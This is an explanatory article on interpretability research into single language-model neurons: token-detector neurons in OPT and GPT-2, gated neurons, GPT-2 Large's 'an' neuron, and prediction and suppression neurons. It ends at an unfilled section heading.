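# Neurons that respond to a single token in language models, and whether hidden states become token-like before output

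## How a transformer turns one token into a prediction of the next

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Most widely used language models are transformers, which pass one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many simple units called neurons. Some neurons are active almost only when the current token is one particular token, and others raise the predicted probability of one particular token. Researchers have also asked, mostly in separate work, whether the vectors come to resemble tokens shortly before the model produces its output.

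### From token to hidden state and back

Suppose a text ends in "Barack" and this name is a single token. The embedding matrix W_E holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the computation starts with the vector for "Barack". According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, these vectors have hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

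No layer overwrites this vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it, in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out roughly like this:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. Each layer adds to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

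Attention moves information between positions. An attention head gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then applies a linear map to the hidden states at those positions and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current hidden state. If "inauguration" appeared earlier in the text, attention can add information about it to the hidden state at "Barack". The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) processes each position separately and contains the neurons.

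Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, where it stays until another layer adds its opposite. Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors for input and output tokens mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to store other information. They preferred the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because they thought the vector at a position often has space reserved for tokens other than the one at that position.

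Before each attention step and each MLP, and once more after the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and other newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The final normalised vector then meets the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary token. The dot product of the vector with a row is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

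p = softmax(W_U · Norm(x_final))

Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

Deleting all of a transformer's layers leaves the product W_U W_E, a direct path from the current token to the scores for the next. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best such a model can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token. "Obama" often follows "Barack", so the direct path should give "Obama" a high score when the current token is "Barack". The unembedding is therefore not the inverse of the embedding, despite its name, because an inverse would map "Barack" back to itself.

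Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Their embeddings are called tied, while models with two separate tables have untied embeddings. With tied embeddings, the direct path from input to output is symmetric. Before normalisation, it gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", and the layers in between have to correct this. Tying also makes weights harder to interpret. If a neuron's weights line up with the vector for "cat", the vector might represent "cat" as the current input or as the predicted next token. For this reason, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, repeated their analysis of output weights on five Pythia models, which have untied embeddings and 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and got largely the same results.

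### What one neuron does

In its classic form the MLP computes

W_out · σ(W_in x + b)

where x is the normalised hidden state, b is a vector of learned offsets and σ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. (Some models add a second offset at the end.) A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has entries. Each neuron owns one row of W_in, its input weights w_in, and one column of W_out, its output weights w_out. Its activation is the number n = σ(w_in · x + b), and its whole contribution to the model is to add n times w_out to the hidden state.

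A neuron "reads" the hidden state by taking its dot product with w_in, which is large when the hidden state points in the direction of w_in. It "writes" by adding a varying multiple of one fixed direction, w_out. The offset b works as a threshold. When b is strongly negative, the neuron stays inactive unless the hidden state closely matches w_in. Gurnee and colleagues found large negative offsets and rare activation in the neurons that reappear when the same model is retrained from a different random start.

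The function σ determines what it means for a neuron to fire. The oldest choice, ReLU, returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron that isn't firing outputs exactly zero. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so its output for negative z is small but not zero, about −0.15 at −0.5 and −0.004 at −3. Swish multiplies z by the logistic function of z and behaves similarly, but it approaches zero more slowly and is still about −0.14 at −3. GELU and Swish neurons therefore have no natural threshold for firing, and researchers have to choose one. Gurnee and colleagues, who worked on GELU models, counted every activation above zero as firing.

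Gated neurons complicate things further. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried MLPs in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies the results. In the version called SwiGLU the activation is

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

A gated MLP has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. The gated versions predicted missing text slightly better than ReLU did, but he offered no explanation for this. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU, one of the gated versions.

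The second factor can be negative, so a gated neuron can be strongly active with either sign, adding w_out when its activation is positive and subtracting w_out when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, and count only the strongest activations, about 50, as "on". This cut-off ignores weak activations, which can also matter. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in the model OLMo-7B that usually lowers the score of "again". When "again" is a plausible continuation but not yet a strong one, the gate value falls slightly below zero, Swish returns a small negative number, and the neuron raises the score of "again" instead.

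### The logit effect

Since w_out goes into a sum that W_U later turns into scores, multiplying the two directly gives the neuron's logit effect, W_U · w_out. It contains one number per vocabulary token, which is how much one unit of activation raises or lowers that token's score.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens, hidden states of two numbers and no normalisation, and its current hidden state is (0, 1). If a neuron with w_out = (1, 0) fires with activation 1, the hidden state becomes (1, 1).

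| Token | Row of W_U | Logit before | Logit effect | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 0) | 0 | +3 | 3 | 24.5% | 70.5% |
| dog | (1, 1) | 1 | +1 | 2 | 66.5% | 25.9% |
| the | (1, −1) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 9.0% | 3.5% |

The neuron raises all three logits but increases the probability of only "cat". The +1 that all three tokens share cancels in the softmax, so "dog" remains 7.4 times as likely as "the". If this were a gated neuron with activation −1, the same weights would lower the probability of "cat" to about 4%.

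The logit effect can be computed from the weights alone, without any text, but it covers only the direct route from the neuron to the output. Later layers may also respond to what the neuron has added, which matters a great deal for a neuron in layer 2 and hardly at all for one in the last layer. Even in the last layer, the final normalisation can make the logit effect misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 model with some of the largest weights in the network and almost no logit effect. When they forced its activation up, the hidden state grew, so LayerNorm divided by a larger number and all the logits shrank together. This made the model less certain but barely changed the ranking of the tokens.

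Researchers measure a unit's total effect, direct and indirect, by intervening in a running model. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another and see how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying an MLP output from one prompt to another changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". In ablation, researchers replace a unit's contribution with zero, its average, or its value on some other input. Both methods have known weaknesses. Setting an activation to zero can put the model into a state it never reaches on real text, and later components sometimes compensate for the missing contribution, so a small effect does not show that the unit did nothing.

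### Polysemantic neurons and learned features

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons. A model may represent a concept as a direction that runs across many neurons, so no single neuron corresponds to it. A model may also represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which works tolerably well as long as few of them occur at once. Under this second arrangement, called superposition, some neurons have to respond to more than one concept.

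A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a separate small network that takes an activation vector z from the model, computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (z − b_dec) + b_enc)

and tries to rebuild z as W_dec f + b_dec. The vector f has many more entries than z, and the training penalises their total size along with the error of reconstruction, so that only a few entries are non-zero on any input. Each entry, together with its column of W_dec, is a sparse autoencoder feature: a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs and, if all goes well, stands for one concept. In one small model, Ferrando and colleagues report, 512 neurons turned out to hold tens of thousands of such features. A transcoder is a close relative that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

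Researchers again dispute how far these learned features improve on plain neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that about half of the active features in late layers closely matched a single neuron in both input and output directions. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but its weaker ones are clearly more mixed. The learned features were much better at picking out narrow patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. The case for single neurons is therefore much better in late layers than in early ones, and better for strong activations than for weak ones.

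### Detecting a token, promoting a token, resembling a token

Three claims are easy to confuse, though none implies another: that a unit fires on one input token, that a unit promotes one output token, and that the whole hidden state comes to resemble a token.

A neuron that fires on "cat" does not necessarily promote "cat", because w_in and w_out are separate vectors and training can produce any relation between them. Gerstner and Schütze compared them in 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, about three quarters of the neurons had output weights with no strong similarity to either set of their input weights. Some of the rest strengthened the direction they detected, and others weakened it. A neuron that detects a token may also promote no token at all, if its output is useful only to later layers.

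A neuron that promotes one output token also doesn't have to respond to only one input token. A neuron of OLMo-7B in the same study promotes "review" and related tokens when the hidden state already leans toward "review", for example at the line break after the description of an e-book. The neuron responds to a context, which many different input tokens can supply.

Each neuron adds only one term to the sum that makes up the hidden state. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons as well as its attention heads, so a few neurons that each promote one token are not enough to determine the total. The hidden state can also move straight toward a token that no single neuron boosts most, so its direction doesn't show which tokens individual neurons promote. In the toy model, a neuron that adds (1, 3) boosts "dog" most, and one that adds (1, −3) boosts "the" most. Together they add (2, 0), which points exactly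 along the row for "cat".

"Resemble" is ambiguous, because a hidden state can predict a token with near certainty while most of its length lies in directions other than that token's row of W_U. If the toy model had a third dimension that W_U ignores, the hidden states (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 50) would, normalisation aside, produce the same logits and the same confident prediction of "cat". But the first would be parallel to the row for "cat", and the second would be almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of 0.04. Methods called lenses, which turn intermediate hidden states into token scores, pick up the prediction but can miss the rest of the hidden state.

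## Neurons that detect a particular input token

Much of the evidence that single neurons respond to single tokens comes from OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Because OPT uses ReLU, the researchers could record whether each neuron fired at each position without choosing a threshold. They did this on more than 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and computer code.

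### The 95% test

Voita and colleagues wanted neurons that fire if and only if the current token belongs to a small group, whatever text came before it. Few neurons do this without exception, so the test tolerates 5% of errors in each direction. It has three steps:

1. Count how many tokens it takes to account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, and keep the neuron if the answer is between 1 and 5.
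2. List the tokens that trigger the neuron reliably, meaning that it fires at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the tokens on this list together account for at least 95% of its activations.

The beginning-of-sentence token doesn't count, because for many neurons it causes most of the activations.

Suppose "cat" occurs 600 times in the text and a neuron fires on 590 of them (98%), while "Cat" occurs 380 times and the neuron fires on 370 (97%). Both tokens go on the list, and together they account for 960 activations. If the neuron fires 1,000 times in total, that is 96% of its activations, and it passes. With 1,100 total activations, the share drops to 87% and the neuron fails.

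The list of reliable triggers matters because a few tokens can account for nearly all of a neuron's activations without any of them being enough to activate it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,100 activations fall on "cats", which occurs 400 times. Three tokens now account for 1,060 activations, or 96%, so the neuron passes the initial count. But it fires on only a quarter of the occurrences of "cats", so its response to that token also depends on something else in the context. "Cats" is therefore left off the list, which lowers the share to 87%, and the neuron fails.

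These conditions don't require a token to appear a minimum number of times, so a neuron that fires on all three appearances of a rare token and nowhere else would pass. Three appearances are weak evidence about whether it would fire on a fourth. The test also doesn't account for how strongly a neuron fires, so a barely positive activation counts as much as a very large one.

### How many detectors there are, and where

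In the 66B model, 5,351 neurons passed, about 0.23% of its 2,359,296 MLP neurons (64 layers of 36,864 each). These detectors are concentrated in the first half of the network, but even if all of them were in the first 32 layers, they would make up only 0.45% of the neurons there.

The first half of the network also has many neurons that never fire. When Voita and colleagues ran the models on a larger collection of more than 20 million tokens, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the 66B model stayed at zero. The other neurons in these layers fired unusually rarely. The second half of the network had almost no silent neurons. Some of the silent neurons may detect patterns so rare that they didn't appear in the 20 million tokens.

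Voita and colleagues suggest this has to do with how many things each layer has to represent. Early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases. There are a lot of these, but a big enough model can reserve neurons for many of them. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons available, so each neuron has to help represent several. If this is right, larger models should have more detectors, and they do. They also have more neurons that respond to particular sequences of two or three tokens, and the gap between large and small models is even wider for these neurons.

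In the smaller models, the number of detectors per layer rises at first and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer.

The 350-million-parameter model doesn't fit this pattern. It has no silent neurons, and few of its neurons respond to only a handful of tokens. Its neurons are built like those of the other OPT models, but it normalises the hidden state after each attention step and MLP rather than before. If such a small change can have this effect, models with a different kind of neuron may also have detectors in different numbers or places.

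Across all layers, the detectors of the 66B model cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary, but no single layer covers more than 1,500. Each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it don't, so the detectors for a given token tend to be in one part of the network, which differs from token to token. Voita and colleagues compare the layers to an ensemble that divides up the work, rather than a chain in which each layer refines the previous one's result. They connect this to earlier experiments in which dropping or reordering a transformer's layers did little harm.

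Most detectors respond to a group of tokens, usually variants of one word. OPT's vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter, and with and without a space in front, so "weather" has four tokens. One neuron in layer 5 detects all four. A neuron in layer 10 detects "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool", among others, and another in the same layer detects eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself". This exceeds the limit of five, presumably because the five most frequent forms already account for 95% of the activations and the rarer ones are added to the list of reliable triggers afterwards. "Word detector" would often be a better name than "token detector", though the pronoun neuron responds to something closer to a grammatical category than to a word.

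### Output weights that oppose the trigger

Voita and colleagues also computed each detector's logit effect and looked at both ends of the resulting list of tokens. For over 80% of the detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that trigger them. Three examples from the 66B model show the pattern, with values for one unit of activation:

| Layer | Tokens that trigger the neuron | Some tokens it raises most | Effect on forms of the trigger |
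|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | title, Title, titles | holder (+0.08), holders (+0.07), sponsor (+0.06) | −0.06 to −0.09 |
| 5 | weather, Weather | patterns (+0.11), conditions (+0.10), proof (+0.07) | −0.07 |
| 10 | school, School, schools and others | girl (+0.10), boy (+0.09), district (+0.09) | −0.12 to −0.15 |

The tokens at the top are likely continuations, as in "weather patterns", "weatherproof", "schoolgirl" and "school district", and those near the bottom are the triggers themselves. Each unit of activation of the "weather" neuron raises the score of "patterns" relative to that of "weather" by 0.18. An activation of 5 would raise it by 0.9, making "patterns" about 2.5 times as likely relative to "weather", if we ignore normalisation and the later layers.

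Such a neuron is useful because OPT's embeddings are tied. Any part of the "weather" embedding that remains in the final hidden state raises the score of "weather" as the next token, and that prediction is nearly always wrong. As with "Barack" and "Obama", the direct path also gives "patterns" after "weather" the same score as "weather" after "patterns". A neuron that fires only on "weather" can correct both problems by lowering the score of a repeated "weather" and raising the score of "patterns" after "weather" without raising that of "weather" after "patterns".

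Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes the identity of the input token from the residual stream. As far as they know, this is the first example of a transformer mechanism that specialises in removing information from the stream. Earlier research had mostly looked at the tokens that a neuron promotes, which fit the view that the input token's identity is never removed and is gradually obscured by what later layers add.

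The evidence for this is suggestive, but it concerns only the direction of the weights. A random vector would point away from a given token about half the time, so 80% is well above chance. But a negative sign doesn't measure how much of the token's embedding remains after the neuron fires. To measure that, one would have to compare how well the input token can be recovered from the hidden state with the detectors switched on and off.

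Tied embeddings also make the purpose of these weights unclear. A neuron that subtracts the direction for "weather" might be deleting a record of the input, or it might be lowering the score of a bad prediction. Gerstner and Schütze favor the second reading, describing these neurons as suppressing repetitions. The pronoun neuron in layer 10 fits that reading fairly well. It fires on "he", "him" and "himself", but the tokens it lowers most are forms of "his", which aren't among its listed triggers. "His" is a poor continuation after "he", so lowering it makes sense as a correction to the prediction, but less obviously as a way to remove a record that the input was "he".

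Detectors can't fully explain how the input token fades, since about four fifths of OPT's vocabulary has none. Less selective neurons may also contribute. Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and the smallest Pythia model they studied, almost all neurons that fire very often have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, with cosines down to about −0.8. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network. When one of them fires, it partly cancels the direction that made it fire, whichever token that direction came from. Gurnee and colleagues didn't connect this finding with the fading of the input token and listed it among the results they couldn't explain.

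### Unigram neurons in GPT-2

The same researchers found token detectors, which they called unigram neurons, by a different method. They first asked which neurons reappear when GPT-2 is retrained from a different random start. They recorded the activations of five such models on 100 million tokens and looked for pairs of neurons, one from each of two models, that fired on the same inputs. To rule out accidental matches, they subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer together. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had a remaining correlation above 0.5. Unigram neurons were the most common kind among these, so they are at least partly a regular product of training rather than a quirk of one model.

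GPT-2 uses GELU, so counting activations is less natural than it is for OPT. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a simple label explains. Let v be the neuron's activations over the whole text, let y be 1 wherever the current token is, say, "on" and 0 elsewhere, and let β be the fraction of positions where y is 1. The score is the reduction in variance:

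1 − ((1 − β) · Var(v | y = 0) + β · Var(v | y = 1)) / Var(v)

The numerator is the variance left over after we know whether the token is "on". A score of 1 means the label determines the activation exactly, and a score of 0 means the label doesn't help predict it at all.

Suppose "on" makes up 1% of a text. A neuron's activation averages 3 on this token, with a variance of 0.25, and 0 elsewhere, with a variance of 0.01. The leftover variance is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0124. The difference between the two averages adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 3², or 0.0891, for a total variance of 0.1015. The score is 1 − 0.0124/0.1015, or about 0.88. If the neuron responded just as strongly to a second, equally common word, the score for "on" would drop to about 0.46, because half of its strong activations would fall where the label is 0.

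Unlike the count used for OPT, this score takes the strength of the activations into account and needs no cut-off for firing. It also doesn't require a neuron to fire on 95% of a token's occurrences. The two studies therefore don't measure quite the same property, and their numbers shouldn't be compared directly. Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred such tests, with labels for particular tokens, spelling and grammar, on the neurons that recurred across models. The results show which kinds are most common among those neurons, but not how many unigram neurons GPT-2 has in all.

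Unigram neurons are mostly in the first two of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, while OPT-66B has detectors well beyond its second layer. Size may explain part of the difference, since OPT-66B is more than a hundred times larger, but the activation functions and the way neurons were selected also differ.

Some unigram neurons respond to a particular letter. They fire most strongly on the token that consists of that letter alone and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found these alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. They also repeated the token tests with the labels shifted by one position and found neurons that respond to the previous token, for example to whether it contains a comma. Most of these were in layers 4 to 6. Attention must copy information about the previous token into the hidden state before these neurons can detect it.

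Many tokens have several unigram neurons that look nearly identical. This surprised Gurnee and colleagues, because one neuron with larger output weights could apparently do the same job. They considered four explanations. Training penalises large weights, so spreading the job over several neurons might reduce the penalty. Some duplicates might be left over from earlier in training and no longer be useful. The neurons might make independent errors, so that their sum is more reliable than any one of them. Or they might respond to the same token but differ in the rarer things they respond to. When the researchers compared weights, they found very few literal copies, which favours the last two explanations.

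Some of the near-duplicates also respond differently to different uses of a token. The token "an" can be a word, the beginning of a word as in "anagram", or the middle of one as in "gigantism". Gurnee and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation separately for these cases and found that some duplicates behave alike across them while others don't. They concluded that a token's embedding may not hold all the information the model needs about the token, and that the neurons form an "extended" embedding with more capacity.

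This explanation is incomplete, because a neuron that always fires equally strongly on "on" adds the same vector every time, and the embedding of "on" could have included that vector. One possible reason it doesn't is that GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input tokens and predictions. A neuron can change what "on" contributes as an input without changing how the model scores "on" as a prediction. Timing may also matter, because the first attention step may need the plain identity of the token while later steps may work better with something added or taken away, and a fixed embedding can't provide both. For "an", the neurons can combine the token with its neighbours, which an embedding table can't do because it has one entry for all uses of the token.

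On this account, adding information about a token and removing its identity could be two parts of the same adjustment. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't report whether their unigram neurons suppress the tokens that activate them. In the peer-reviewed version of the OPT study, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) cite the GPT-2 work to support their findings about suppressed tokens. However, the suppression neurons in that work are in the last layers and lower the probability of possible next tokens, so that work doesn't confirm that early neurons remove the current token.

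### Detectors in gated models

OPT and GPT-2 lack the gated neurons of more recent open models, and Voita and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other architectures and activation functions. No comparable count appears to exist for a gated model. The 95% test can't produce one in its original form, because a SwiGLU activation is almost never exactly zero and a neuron would therefore count as firing at practically every position. If a neuron responded strongly to all 980 occurrences of "cat" and "Cat" in 5 million tokens and was close to zero elsewhere, these occurrences would make up only 0.02% of its non-zero activations. Anyone repeating the study on a gated model would have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as firing.

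They would also have to test positive and negative activations separately, because the two signs of one neuron can have different triggers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes single neurons briefly, with a separate entry for each sign. One neuron in layer 20 is described as "there" for positive activations and "exist" for negative ones. A neuron in layer 19 is described as "Wins", and one in layer 22 as "than" in comparisons. These sound like token detectors, but the descriptions don't show that the neurons fire on most occurrences of the token or that they rarely fire on anything else. The entry for "than" also includes a condition on the context, which a strict detector wouldn't have.

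Gated neurons may be better suited than ReLU neurons to picking out one token. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two sets of input weights are nearly perpendicular yet seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1), which might be the direction of a token. A neuron that needs only the first entry to be positive responds to half of the plane, while one that needs both to be positive has a strong positive response in only a quarter of it, which makes it easier to exclude similar tokens.

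There is less evidence that gated models remove the input token early, as OPT seems to. Gerstner and Schütze looked for neurons whose output weights oppose a direction they detect. In all 12 gated models they studied, these neurons tended to be in the last few layers. The early-middle layers mostly did the opposite. In layers 7 to 11 of Llama-3.2-3B, about half the neurons wrote along a direction they detected, and most of these strengthened it. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a reason to doubt that the results on OPT and GPT-2 apply to gated models.

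This is a reason for doubt but doesn't settle the matter. They classify neurons by comparing input weights with output weights, while the OPT result compares output weights with the vector of the triggering token, and they say that OPT's detectors may or may not belong to the class they describe. Rare neurons are also hard to see in a layer's general trend. If detectors made up 0.2% of an early layer and every one removed its trigger, the vast majority of the layer's neurons could still strengthen what they detect.

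In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give a better idea of what an ordinary gated neuron responds to. They took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each neuron, they searched for a direction close to its gate weights that also aligned strongly with a few vocabulary tokens. They then masked those tokens and searched again, 50 times in all. Together, the directions reproduced the original weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

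To check whether these directions were meaningful, the researchers had a language model describe each one and write 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. In layer 18 of Llama, the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the fitting examples for 71% of the directions, compared with 25% of random directions. In layer 4 of Gemma, which is closer to where one would look for token detectors, only 46% of the directions passed this test, compared with 17% of random ones. Removing one direction from a neuron's weights reduced the neuron's response to the matching inputs and left its response to others largely intact. A typical neuron in these layers therefore seems to respond to a mixture of many small groups of tokens, although the researchers chose the number 50 themselves, so it isn't evidence of how many groups there are.

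None of this rules out a small population of token detectors among the other neurons. If they were as rare in Gemma or Llama as in OPT-66B, about four in five random samples of 100 neurons would contain none.

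## Neurons that raise or lower the score of a particular output token

Unlike token detectors, which are distinguished by when they fire, some neurons are distinguished by what they add to the hidden state. Their logit effect, W_U · w_out, is concentrated on one output token or a small set of tokens. These neurons are mostly in the second half of the network, while token detectors are mostly in the first.

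### The neuron for "an"

A language model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the next word, even though the correct choice depends on how that word sounds. In 2023, researchers at a 48-hour hackathon looked for the part of GPT-2 that makes this choice. On the prompt they studied, about half of the effect came from a single neuron, number 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons each.

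The researchers first needed a prompt on which the model confidently predicts "an" (the token includes a leading space). They gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large. The prompt that finally worked mentioned an apple and ended with "picked". Its first sentence made an article likely at that point. Without it, continuations such as "picked up" were more likely. GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. When the researchers replaced "apple" with "lemon", the prediction changed to "a".

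They then applied the unembedding to the hidden state after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, and tracked the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". This difference moved toward "a", the more common article, over roughly the first 30 layers, then jumped toward "an" after the MLP of layer 31.

To find out what caused the jump, the researchers ran the model on the lemon prompt and copied in activations from the apple prompt. They measured the result as

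recovery = (patched difference − lemon difference) / (apple difference − lemon difference)

Suppose the difference is +2 on the apple prompt and −2 on the lemon prompt. A patch that raises the lemon prompt's difference to 0 recovers 50% of the gap, and the two articles then have equal scores.

Patching the whole MLP of layer 31 recovered 49%, and patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50%. The layer's other 5,119 neurons therefore had a slightly negative combined effect, although some of their individual effects may have cancelled out. The researchers weren't sure why the patch recovered only half. They suggested that a later layer, still responding to the lemon prompt, may have pushed the scores back toward "a".

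Neuron 892 also depends on information computed elsewhere in the model. Patching attention outputs suggested that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" in layer 26. The neuron's input weights also point toward "an", though less strongly than its output weights, so it probably amplifies a weak prediction already in the hidden state.

A single prompt can't show what the neuron does in general, so the researchers also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. They grouped positions by the neuron's activation and computed how often "an" was the top prediction in each group. The proportion rose somewhat unevenly with the activation until "an" was always the top prediction.

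Across the whole text, "an" was the top prediction about 1,500 times but occurred 12,000 times. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 Large systematically under-predicts "an", but a model with perfectly accurate probabilities could produce the same counts. If "an" has a 30% chance at some position and "a" has a 50% chance, that model's top prediction would always be "a", even though "an" would occur 30% of the time.

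### Searching for more neuron–token pairs

The neuron has this effect through its output weights. The researchers took the dot product of w_out with each token's embedding and called it the neuron's congruence with that token. Because GPT-2's embeddings are tied, congruence is one entry of the logit effect. Neuron 892 is more congruent with "an" than with any other token, and no other neuron is as congruent with "an". Its next most congruent tokens include versions of "an" with a capital letter or without the space. A few other neurons also have fairly high congruence with "an", which may be why neuron 892's activation doesn't predict the token perfectly.

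Congruence measures the effect of one unit of activation, so it can mislead when comparing neurons that fire at different strengths. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and offset while halving its output weights leaves its function unchanged but halves its congruence. The same is nearly true of GELU neurons at large activations. Cosine similarity avoids this problem by ignoring the length of w_out, but that length also affects how much the neuron changes the scores.

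The researchers next looked for other neurons responsible for a single token. They started with tokens whose most congruent neuron was much more congruent than the second. This led them to neuron 1921 in layer 28, which promotes "though". Its activation was a poor predictor of when the model outputs "though", because the neuron also promotes "however". Cases where it fired and the model chose "however" counted as failures to predict "though".

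They then required the preference to be exclusive, meaning that the token should have no other highly congruent neuron and the neuron should have no other highly congruent token. Suppose a neuron's congruence is 12 with "though" and 11 with "however", and the second-best neuron for "though" scores 5. The neuron leads the next neuron by 7, which meets the first condition, but "though" leads "however" by only 1, which fails the second.

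The best pair under this rule was neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i". In each of the five best pairs, the token became the model's top prediction much more often as the neuron's activation rose. But these five pairs don't show how far down the ranking the relationship holds.

High congruence without the exclusivity rule is weak evidence. When the researchers listed the most congruent neuron for each token, some of the highest scores belonged to odd tokens known to cause problems in GPT-2. These tokens also ranked near the top for many different neurons. The researchers tentatively attributed this to hubness, the tendency of a few vectors in a high-dimensional space to be close to many others. If they are right, a neuron can have high congruence with such a token even when its function is unrelated to that token.

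### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Congruence requires a particular token to test. Gurnee and colleagues instead looked at the shape of a neuron's logit effects over the whole vocabulary. If e is the effect on a token, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the effects, then

skew = average of ((e − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((e − μ) / s)⁴

The fourth power makes kurtosis very large when a few tokens lie far from the rest. The third power keeps the sign, so skew shows whether those tokens lie above or below the rest. Four made-up neurons with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens illustrate the difference:

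| Type of neuron | Logit effects | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.001 | +31.6 | 998 |
| Suppression | −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.001 | −31.6 | 998 |
| Partition | +1 on half the tokens, −1 on the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None of these | Bell curve with a small spread | 0.001 | 0 | 3 |

Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two groups and raise the scores of one relative to the other. Unlike the other two types, they are identified by the variance of their effects on token scores.

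Kurtosis doesn't measure whether the affected tokens are related, since ten unrelated tokens would give the same value as ten related ones. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether properties of the tokens, such as spelling, account for the logit effects. One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't. The year neuron can raise hundreds of tokens at once, so not every prediction neuron promotes a single token the way neuron 892 does.

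The location of these neurons was very consistent across five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starts. Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network until the very end, where there were suddenly many more suppression neurons. The Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

Earlier work had described MLPs as building a prediction by promoting tokens. Gurnee and colleagues argue that late MLPs also build it by suppressing tokens, and that the last layers mainly sharpen or correct predictions made in earlier layers.

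This may explain why the suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years, for example, is especially active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. If the earlier layers put the probability of a year at 95% when it should be 80%, lowering all the year logits by about 1.6 corrects the error, and a year remains the most likely continuation. The neuron would then be useful even though it usually lowers the score of the right answer.

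### Firing on one token and promoting another

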